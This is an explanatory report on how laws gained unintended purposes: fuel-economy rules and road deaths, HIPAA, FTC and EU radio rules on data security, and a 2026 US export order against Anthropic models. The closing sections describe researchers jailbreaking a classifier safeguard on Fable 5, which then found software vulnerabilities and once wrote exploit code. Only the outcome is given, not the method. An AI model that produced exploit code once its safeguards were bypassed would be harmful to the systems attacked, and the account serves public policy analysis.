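The National Research Council, another part of the National Academies, reviewed the standards in *Effectiveness and Impact of Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Standards* (2002). Its committee found that without them, the country's vehicles would have used about 14% more fuel. But most of its members also concluded that the switch to lighter and smaller cars in the late 1970s and early 1980s had probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths in 1993, roughly 3% to 6% of the 40,000 or so road deaths in the US that year. The estimate covers the whole loss of weight, but the standards caused only part of it, because people also bought smaller cars in response to high petrol prices.

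Two committee members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, dissented. They considered the link between fuel economy and deaths much more uncertain than the majority did. They pointed out that a study may show that people in light cars die more often without showing what would happen if every vehicle became lighter at the same time.

Bento, Gillingham and Roth (2017) studied that question in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion and Accident Fatalities*. They estimated how the standards had changed the weights of light, medium and heavy vehicles separately, and how the new mix affected crash deaths. The standards had reduced the average weight and widened the spread. The wider spread caused deaths, as the critics feared, but the lower average prevented more, so the standards reduced deaths overall.

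The 2002 committee counted the effect of all the weight that cars had lost, while Bento and colleagues counted only the part they could trace to the standards. This explains some of the difference between the two studies, but they still disagree about whether the standards raised or lowered deaths. The answer depends on what mix of vehicles Americans would have driven without the law, which nobody can observe. The later study is better designed to address this question because it separates the effect of average weight from that of the spread of weights, but it is a single estimate that depends on a model of the car market. Together, the studies suggest that the standards had a modest effect on deaths, but its direction is unknown.

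Regulators changed the rules in a way that eased the problem. Since 2011 a vehicle's fuel-economy target has depended on its footprint, the area between its four wheels, and larger vehicles have lower targets. In 2012 a small Honda with a footprint of 40 square feet had a target of 36 miles per gallon, while the Ford F-150, a large pickup, had a target of 22. A company now gains little by shrinking a car, because the smaller car has a higher target. It can still save fuel by using lighter materials.

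### The safety argument in the 2026 revision

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the fuel economy standards, although its main job is preventing crashes. In September 2026 it cut them sharply. According to National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026), the new rule implies a fleet average of 34.9 miles per gallon by model year 2031, compared with 49.3 under the old standards, and takes effect on 30 November 2026.

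The summary of NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as bringing the programme into line with the law and removing distortions in how companies design cars. Reducing crashes is not part of that stated purpose, although the rule's name includes the word "safer". Officials made the safety case mostly in public statements. "Newer cars are safer cars," the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in a statement carried by The Pulse of NH's *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers*. He argues that weaker standards make new cars cheaper, so people replace their old ones sooner. The US Department of Transportation claims in *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative* that the rule will save 1,900 lives "by encouraging new car sales".

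NHTSA's own figures for the proposed version of the rule support a different conclusion. Its *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2025) projected the change in deaths from 2024 to 2050 and divided it among three causes.

| Cause | Change in deaths, 2024–2050 |
|---|---|
| Less driving, because each mile costs more in fuel | 1,528 fewer |
| Quicker replacement of old cars with new ones | 66 fewer |
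| Changes in vehicle weight | 27 more |
| Total | 1,567 fewer |

Nearly all of the projected gain comes from people driving less because their cars burn more petrol. The Transportation Research Board had to subtract the same effect in 1984 to isolate the effect of the speed limit. The newer cars in Morrison's argument account for 66 lives over 27 years. This small share is unsurprising because the agency expected the proposal to change sales by no more than 0.5% in any year. The final rule differs from the proposal in several details, so the split may have shifted, but it would have to shift enormously for new car sales to explain 1,900 lives.

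NHTSA expected somewhat fewer than 370,000 deaths over the period under the old standards, and the proposal would prevent only about 0.4% of them in total. The agency gives no margin of error for the effects of driving and sales. Its estimates of the effect of vehicle weight, which has been central to the argument for decades, are statistically indistinguishable from zero. It also assumes that drivers already take 90% of the risk into account when they decide to make a trip, so it offsets most of the value of the lives saved against the value of the trips people give up.

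The first Trump administration made the same argument when it weakened the standards in 2020. NHTSA promised about 3,300 fewer deaths in crashes because newer vehicles are safer. Opponents of the rollback point instead to deaths from air pollution. The head of the American Lung Association, quoted in Truthout's *Trump Rollback of Fuel Economy Standards Will Deal Blows to Climate*, says that fuel economy standards save lives through cleaner air. NHTSA's own analysis supports him at least on the direction of the effect, since it shows higher costs from sulphur, nitrogen oxide and soot pollution under the weaker standards. Both sides can therefore claim to be saving lives. When a rule's side effect is small and could be either good or bad, people tend to adopt whichever estimate supports their existing view of the rule's main goal.

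### What happens when the first goal loses its backing

The speed limit had a stronger case for saving lives than the fuel economy standards did, and for some years that was why it stayed in force. After the oil crisis passed, the limit's defenders were mostly safety groups, including the National Safety Council and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. They delayed full repeal until 1995, when Congress ended the limit despite estimates that it had saved thousands of lives.

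Part of the trouble was that the 55 mph limit made more sense for saving fuel than for preventing crashes. A car wastes petrol at 70 mph on any road, so a fuel law can reasonably set one national limit. A safety law would start with the most dangerous roads, but the 55 mph limit slowed traffic most on some of the safest. Once fuel was plentiful, supporters had to defend a limit that nobody had chosen for safety. Limits on lead in petrol avoided this problem because the EPA could also set them on health grounds.

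The fuel economy standards survived longer because they acquired a second purpose. According to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026), the United States has become the world's largest oil producer since 1975, and climate change has replaced oil imports as the main reason for many changes to the rules. That left the standards dependent on a goal that one of the two main parties now rejects. In July 2025 Congress reduced the fine for missing the standards to zero, so they remained law but companies could ignore them without paying. The Trump administration weakened the targets 14 months later. A safety measure that depended on the old standards would have lost its force when Congress eliminated the fine, however useful it was.

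By then, war with Iran was disrupting the flow of oil, the kind of problem that had originally led to the standards. CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* reports that petrol cost an average of $4.47 a gallon on the day the government announced the new rule, up from $2.98 before the war.

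## How did laws on insurance, consumer deception and radio equipment come to require computer security?

Lawmakers or officials deliberately used laws on other subjects to make companies protect data, whereas the 55 mph limit and the fuel economy standards were not written to prevent crashes. The US Congress put a security clause into a 1996 law on health insurance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, used a 1938 ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The European Union activated a dormant clause in its law on radio equipment. All three rules changed what companies had to do and document, but there is much less evidence that they kept attackers out.

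### Insurance claims and the Security Rule

The U.S. *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996* (HIPAA) became law on 21 August 1996. Its main subject is "portability", which lets people keep their health cover when they change jobs. Another part, on "administrative simplification", aims to cut paperwork by requiring the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to set standard formats for insurers, hospitals and doctors to exchange claims, enrolments and payments electronically. HHS later expected this part to save the industry $29.9 billion over ten years.

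The security clause is in the same section as the claims formats, which makes it an attached provision. It requires anyone who keeps or sends health information under the law to maintain "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards against threats they can reasonably anticipate. Security belongs with electronic claims because a thief who breaks into a computer network can copy thousands of medical records at once, which is much harder with paper files. HHS also thought electronic exchange would grow only if the data was secure.

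Congress gave HHS 18 months, until February 1998, to write the detailed standards. HHS proposed a version in August 1998 and published the final Security Rule, *Health Insurance Reform* (2003), on 20 February 2003, five years late. Most organisations had to comply by 20 April 2005, more than eight and a half years after Congress passed the law. (The rule's introduction gives 21 April, but its binding text and HHS's current guidance give the 20th.) Small health plans got an extra year.

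The proposal contained 69 specific measures that every organisation would have had to take. HHS received about 2,350 comments, many complaining that the measures were too burdensome or that detailed requirements would soon be out of date. In the final rule, HHS made only 13 measures compulsory for everyone and called the rest "addressable". An organisation must assess whether an addressable measure is reasonable in its circumstances and adopt it if so. If not, it must record its reasons and use an equivalent alternative where that would be reasonable. For example, a small practice in which everyone shares responsibility for all the patient records may not need a procedure for deciding who can see which ones.

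| Area | Compulsory measures | Addressable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Analyse the risks and reduce them; review logs of system activity; penalise staff who break the rules | |
| Staff training | | Security reminders; protection from malicious software; password management |
| Access to records | A unique identity for each user; a way to reach records in an emergency | Automatic log-off; encryption of stored data |
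| Sending records | | Encryption; checks that nobody has altered the data |
| Breakdowns and disasters | Backups; a recovery plan; a plan for working during an emergency | Testing and revising the plans |
| Old equipment | Safe disposal; erasing data before reuse | Records of where devices have gone |

The rule also covers outside companies that handle the data, such as billing services. A hospital's contract with such a company must require it to protect the data, report security incidents and impose the same duties on its subcontractors.

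Critics objected from the start to leaving encryption to each organisation's judgement. Relias Media's *HIPAA security rule now in its final form* reports that some security experts thought the rule lacked specific guidance in critical areas such as encryption. HHS eventually took a similar view, and in January 2025 it proposed making nearly all the measures compulsory, including encryption.

The original penalties were also mild. HHS could fine an organisation at most $100 per violation, and no more than $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement. It could not fine an organisation that didn't know about a violation and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

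### What HHS could measure

Even if the security of medical records improved around 2005, it would be hard to say how much of the improvement came from the Security Rule. HHS did not know how well organisations protected records before the rule, and wrote that it therefore could not estimate the cost of compliance per organisation. Its consultants at Gartner, a technology research company, reported that some companies had already paid for better security, either because they expected the rule or because they thought it was good business. HHS's separate privacy rules, which applied from April 2003, also led organisations to adopt some of the same protections.

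HHS estimated that 4 million organisations would each spend 16 hours documenting their policies, or 64 million hours in total. It estimated 400 hours a year for documenting security incidents, based on 50 known incidents at eight hours each. Fifty is implausibly low for 4 million organisations, particularly since the rule counts failed break-in attempts as incidents.

Later data on breaches doesn't fill the gap. Congress didn't require health organisations to report breaches of patient data until 2009, four years after most of them had to comply with the Security Rule. Hospitals have since moved many more records from paper to computers, so a rise in reported breaches could reflect more records at risk as much as worse protection.

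Individual cases do show that a company could have a compliance programme and still leak data. LabMD, a laboratory that tested patients for cancer, was subject to HIPAA's security rules. Its compliance programme included staff training, firewalls, password controls and security inspections. In 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on her computer, against company policy. The program was for swapping music and videos, but it also shared her documents folder. From July 2007 to May 2008 that folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, dates of birth, social security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people. Any of the two to five million users typically on the network at a time could have downloaded it.

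LabMD already had a policy against installing the program, so the leak shows why a count of written policies is a poor measure of security. We can't tell from one leak how common leaks were among laboratories that followed the rule. The case became better known for the FTC's response to it.

### A ban on unfair practices

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it banned "unfair methods of competition" but deliberately didn't list them. A Senate committee explained that if the law named 20 unfair practices, companies could still invent others. In 1938, after courts had ruled that the ban protected only competitors, Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" so that the FTC could also protect consumers. This wording gives the FTC very flexible power, which has sometimes got it into trouble. In 1978 it tried to ban all advertising aimed at children as immoral. Congress responded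 by limiting its power over such advertising and cutting off its funding, which closed the agency for several days.

In 1994 Congress wrote a narrower test into the law. The FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The test suits data breaches well, although nobody designed it for computers. Hotel guests can lose money when a thief steals their card numbers from the hotel, and they have no practical way to inspect its firewall before booking.

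In its first data security cases, the FTC accused companies of deceiving consumers. In 2002, for example, it settled with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had promised to protect its customers' privacy and then revealed the email addresses of people who took the antidepressant Prozac. From 2005 the FTC also argued that weak security could be unfair whatever the company had promised. This probably explains why TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes the FTC's approach, dates the FTC's data security cases from 2002, while the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) dates them from 2005.

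The FTC relied on individual cases rather than general rules on data security. It could have written such rules, but the law requires them to define unfair practices "with specificity", and the procedure is slower and more demanding than the one most agencies use. According to the law firm Wiley's *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015), the FTC had brought more than 50 cases by August 2015. Nearly all ended in settlements, so for more than ten years no appeals court decided whether the FTC had the power it was using.

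### Wyndham and the power to act

The hotel company Wyndham was the first to fight such a case in court instead of settling, according to Hogan Lovells' *Analysis of FTC v. Wyndham*. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC sued in June 2012, claiming that Wyndham let its hotels store card numbers unencrypted, had no firewalls in important places and failed to look for malware that hackers had used in an earlier attack. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the company that made the system.

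Wyndham argued that a business can't be treating its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime. If the FTC could regulate hotel computers, it added, the agency could also order shops to post armed guards or sue supermarkets that are sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, rejected these arguments. It replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if it left so many banana peels around that 619,000 customers fell. It also said that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even when a criminal directly causes it, and that Wyndham could hardly claim the second and third attacks were unforeseeable.

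Wyndham made a more serious argument based on several narrower data protection laws that Congress had passed since 1998, covering children's websites, banks and the disposal of credit records. It said Congress would not have needed these laws if the FTC already had a general power over computer security. The court disagreed because the newer laws added to the FTC's general power. They required the FTC to write rules, which it had previously only been allowed to do, and some of them made it easier for the FTC to act.

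Wyndham also complained that it had no fair warning of what the law required. *FTC v. Wyndham Hotels & Resorts, LLC* (2014), from the WLF, a legal foundation that supported the company, likewise argues that no business could know in advance what would count as unfair, because the FTC had never published data security standards. *What the FTC Win on Data Breaches Means* (2015) quotes the judges as having "little difficulty rejecting" this claim. Courts allow laws that regulate business to be quite vague before finding that they give no fair warning.

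The ruling of 24 August 2015 confirmed that the FTC could bring such cases. It did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law, because at that stage the court had to assume the FTC's allegations were true.

### LabMD and the limits of an order

The FTC learned of LabMD's leak from Tiversa, a security company that had downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. Tiversa falsely told LabMD that the file was spreading across file-sharing networks. After LabMD refused to buy, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file. The FTC issued a complaint against LabMD in August 2013.

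The agency's administrative judge dismissed the case, finding no proof that the leak had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. The FTC's commissioners overruled him in July 2016. They found that exposing medical information harmed people's privacy even if nobody misused it, and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The order was to last at least 20 years, although LabMD had stopped operating and was only storing its old patient data.

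The Eleventh Circuit, an appeals court, struck down the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* on 6 June 2018. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but objected that the order did not require LabMD to stop any particular practice. The order instead required the company to rebuild its security to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", according to the ruling as quoted by TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law. A company that breaks an FTC order can face a penalty of up to $41,484 per violation, or per day if the violation continues. The judges thought that punishing a company under such a vague order might violate its constitutional right to due process.

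The court suggested that the FTC might have succeeded with a narrower order, such as one requiring LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs. The installation of one such program had directly caused the leak. But an order limited to that failure would not cover other mistakes, such as using an easily guessed password, and the FTC wanted an order broad enough to prevent other kinds of leaks.

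HHS had faced the same choice between precise and general requirements when it wrote the Security Rule. The industry asked for general standards because it feared that precise ones would be expensive and go out of date. LabMD, facing much larger penalties, objected that the standard applied to it was too general. A company can consistently welcome a flexible duty when the maximum penalty is $100 and fear one when the maximum is $41,484 a day.

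The ruling cast doubt on the broad orders in many of the FTC's settlements but left its power over data security intact. TechFreedom's president therefore went too far in saying the ruling showed that the FTC had been "acting unlawfully for well over a decade". TeachPrivacy notes that the court seems to have avoided a conflict with the Wyndham ruling by assuming the unfairness point. *FTC Rebuked in LabMD Case* explains that the court also left unsettled what kind of injury the FTC has to prove and how much warning it must give companies. In settlements from 2019 onwards, the FTC described the required security measures in more detail.

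The evidence that these cases improved security is weak. The number of settlements reflects how active the FTC was, and their terms record what the companies agreed to do, but neither measures how often hackers got in before and afterwards. Other companies may have strengthened their security for fear of being next. Wyndham apparently didn't, since all three break-ins happened after the FTC had begun bringing such cases. Such cases also usually start after a breach, so they can't help the customers whose data has already been stolen.

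### The radio clause

The EU's Radio Equipment Directive of April 2014 covers almost any product that communicates by radio, from phones and wifi routers to baby monitors. Its main purpose is to let companies sell these products throughout the EU, provided that they are physically safe and don't interfere with other equipment. Article 3(3) lists further requirements, but each takes effect only for the types of product that the European Commission names in a separate regulation.

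Three of the dormant requirements concern security. Equipment must not harm the network or misuse its resources, must contain safeguards for personal data and privacy, and must support features that protect against fraud. These requirements predate 2014, since a 1999 directive contained very similar wording that also needed a Commission decision to take effect.

The Commission activated them in Delegated Regulation 2022/30, adopted in October 2021 and published in January 2022. The network requirement covers radio equipment that can communicate over the internet. The privacy requirement covers toys, childcare devices, wearable devices and internet-connected equipment that handle personal data. The fraud requirement covers internet-connected equipment that people can use to transfer money. Medical devices are among the exceptions. Manufacturers were supposed to comply from 1 August 2024.

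Manufacturers could not easily have complied with the Radio Equipment Directive's privacy requirement, because the directive does not explain what counts as a safeguard. In the EU, such details usually come from technical standards, which the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and a manufacturer that follows the standard in full can then certify its own product. Without an accepted standard, thousands of manufacturers would have had to pay independent testing bodies to assess their designs at about the same time.

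The Commission requested the security standards in August 2022, but the standards organisations needed more time than it had allowed, so in 2023 it postponed the requirements by a year, to 1 August 2025. The standards, known as EN 18031, came out in August 2024, and the Commission accepted them in January 2025.

The Commission attached some conditions to the standards. They deal with passwords in detail but could allow a device whose owner never sets one, so the Commission decided that a manufacturer of such a device could not rely on them to show compliance. Weak passwords are a danger in this market. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, largely by trying factory passwords such as "admin".

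Devices that meet the standards should therefore be harder to break into. But a fall in the number of hacked devices would be much better evidence of security than a manufacturer's declaration that it has followed the standards. Such a fall would take time to appear, because the rule applies only to products that reach the market from August 2025, and older cameras and routers can stay in use for years. Researchers will also have little time to isolate the rule's effect, since the Cyber Resilience Act, a broader EU law on the security of digital products, is due to replace these requirements in December 2027.

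## How did export control law lead to stronger safeguards in an AI model?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, after researchers had bypassed a safeguard on one of them. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, trained a stronger safeguard and began restoring full service within three weeks. The department had repurposed a law meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals, much as the FTC has used consumer protection law against companies with weak computer security. Anthropic's figures show that the new safeguard blocks the reported technique almost every time, but there is much less evidence that it made serious misuse less likely.

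### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have access to the same abilities.

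Researchers at Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass one of the safeguards, a technique known as a jailbreak. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, the order required the company to get the government's permission to export either model from the United States or provide it to foreign nationals anywhere. This restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. By midnight the company had disabled both models for every user worldwide, according to the R Street Institute,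 a free-market think tank. Anthropic's older models stayed available. National Law Review (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped the service for everyone

Export controls mostly work through public lists of items and destinations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. But BIS can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first.

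Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly, usually to stop a maker of chips or chipmaking equipment from supplying particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) accepts that the instrument is old but calls this order's breadth unprecedented. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, had an odd legal basis. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by users from a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

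Commerce used the rule on "deemed exports" to cover foreigners inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a colleague from India on a work visa, the regulations treat this as an export to India, although nothing has left Texas. Colleagues with permanent residence don't count as foreign. The rule makes sense for blueprints, because the colleague can take the knowledge home.

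An employer knows who is looking at its blueprints, but Anthropic knew far less about the people using Fable 5, since an account requires an email address but not a passport. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have solved the problem, because it would have missed foreigners living in America, and anyone abroad can disguise their location with cheap software. Anthropic says it suspended access for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality and an order was already in force.

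Business customers could not easily have done the checking for Anthropic. National Law Review points out that a company's foreign staff might use the models indirectly, through an internal tool that sends requests automatically. Reddie adds that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably by making American customers feel the effects of the order.

The licence requirement concerned who could use the models. Safeguards came into it through the negotiations over ending it.

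### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic spent two weeks going through the Amazon report with officials and Amazon. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. His reason, as quoted by Reddie, was that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to have access. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable because it was meant for the general public.

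Commerce lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding others. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the R Street Institute, it set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days and ruled out any compulsory licence or clearance for frontier models. The institute argues that the export order amounted to the clearance system that the president had just ruled out, with even less process. That is a fair description of what happened to Anthropic, which could not sell its best model until officials were satisfied. But Commerce acted against one company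 after a specific report, so it does not follow that every developer now needs clearance.

Commerce had published no standard that Fable 5 had failed to meet. Just Security urged Commerce to explain what the threat was, what a company had to do to remove it, and whether other models might face the same treatment. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

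### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the model's weights stay on a server and only the answer is sent to Canada. The Commerce Department had the power to stop this only if part of the exchange counted as an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, which he wrote before the letter became public. The table combines his analysis with objections from the Harvard Law Review essay.

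| What the export might be | Argument in favour | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself | Users never receive them, so a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees |
| The model's answers | "Technology" includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks | Commerce restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any kind of answer |
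| Access to the running model | The user gets the benefit of the technology without holding a copy | BIS has traditionally treated the use of hosted software as a service |

A control on weights is the easiest to defend legally, but it could be bad for safety. Rozenshtein warned that it might block access to the model for some of the researchers who could fix the problem. The actual order covered Anthropic's foreign employees until 26 June for Mythos 5 and 30 June for Fable 5, so it may have had that effect for more than two weeks.

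Under the theory about answers, if a safeguard reliably blocks every answer that would help with a cyberattack, foreign users receive nothing that the law controls, and there is no legal reason to keep them out. Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign access only by arguing that the safeguards were too weak, so applying the export rule meant judging how well they worked.

Harvard Law Review focuses on the access theory and finds it weak. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access, because the underlying technology remains hidden. Someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or code.

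Commerce's best reply involves distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. A foreign laboratory could copy some of a model's abilities this way, and Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of doing so. The essay responds by comparing distillation to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the rule on deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a conversation with a model a deemed export.

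This comparison applies only to foreigners who are already in the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For users abroad, the stronger argument is BIS's past advice. In 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing power over the internet is not subject to the export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) adds that, in several opinions, BIS found no export when foreigners used software on an American server without being able to download it.

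The essay argues that other powers would not have served Commerce much better. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A separate emergency order on information technology deals with foreign products coming into the country. The essay concludes that the legal backing for Commerce's order is "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible, but he too thought it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. Judging by the published arguments, Commerce's case was weakest where it applied the order to foreigners inside the country.

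### What happened to the legal question

Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose that builds software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion's programmers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. The order would have hurt Legion even if Anthropic could have checked nationality. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and asked the court to set the order aside. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

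Anthropic did not join the case and instead thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. Legion dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The lawsuit ended before a court could decide whether access to a hosted model is an export.

Congress could settle the question but hasn't. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that the House did not think existing law covered remote access. The Senate had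 not passed the bill as of 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If it doesn't do so before the present Congress ends in early January, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The government had also dropped the one rule that explicitly covered AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have placed the first export controls on model weights and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (Mondaq, *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, 2025). It said the rule would have stifled innovation. Thirteen months later, Commerce therefore had no published category for frontier models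 and used a private letter instead.

BIS formally revoked the Diffusion Rule in a new regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Under the new regulation, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is low, roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

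This brings some remote use of American technology under export control for the first time, but it does not settle the argument about Fable 5, because it concerns access to the computing power of chips, not to models. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that it does not cover computing rented from data centres inside the United States. Even this narrower claim of authority may go beyond the law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. The regulation gives BIS a further power to send "is informed" letters about chips. Commerce has removed its only written control on model weights and has not written one on access to models, but it has kept the tool it used in June.

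### How serious was the flaw?

Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused.

Anthropic describes a much smaller problem, in which the bypass led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the company gave other models the same tasks, it found that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own less capable models.

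Outside opinion mostly favours Anthropic. In remarks quoted by the R Street Institute, a security researcher who reviewed the Amazon findings told reporters that they showed ordinary defensive work. A group of security experts asked the government to reverse its decision, and CyberScoop wrote that the abilities in the report were "by all accounts" not at the cutting edge.

But Anthropic's test shows only that weaker models could handle the particular vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It can't show how Fable 5 would have performed on harder targets once the safeguard was bypassed, where a stronger model would be more dangerous. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and the government has not published evidence to the contrary.

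*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains how the two sides could agree on the facts and still disagree about the order. A government can judge a model by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, and on that test Anthropic's finding is close to a complete defence. Or it can restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available, which makes the finding irrelevant. Hoefer, who works in government relations, thinks critics underrate the second approach. Nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late. The second approach is also easier to administer, because officials don't have to know what every other model can do. Its drawback is that almost every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous.

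Commerce never said which test it was using. If it was using the second, GPT-5.5 should have faced controls too, yet the government reportedly had no plans for any. According to Gold, the government did ask OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. That suggests officials were worried about more than one company, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

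Some observers suspected that the export order was revenge. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In August a federal judge ruled that the label violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In a separate case, a divided appeals court panel has allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's models, and the company has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Both cases concern the Pentagon's actions and don't establish why Commerce acted. A single source also reported that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to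 Mythos, but Anthropic says the government never raised this with it.

### What Anthropic changed

Fable 5 already had classifiers, the screening programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic had set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so that they would be less likely to miss dangerous ones. It calls this a safety margin. In the company's view, the Amazon technique got requests within this margin past the classifiers, but not the dangerous requests the margin was meant to protect against.

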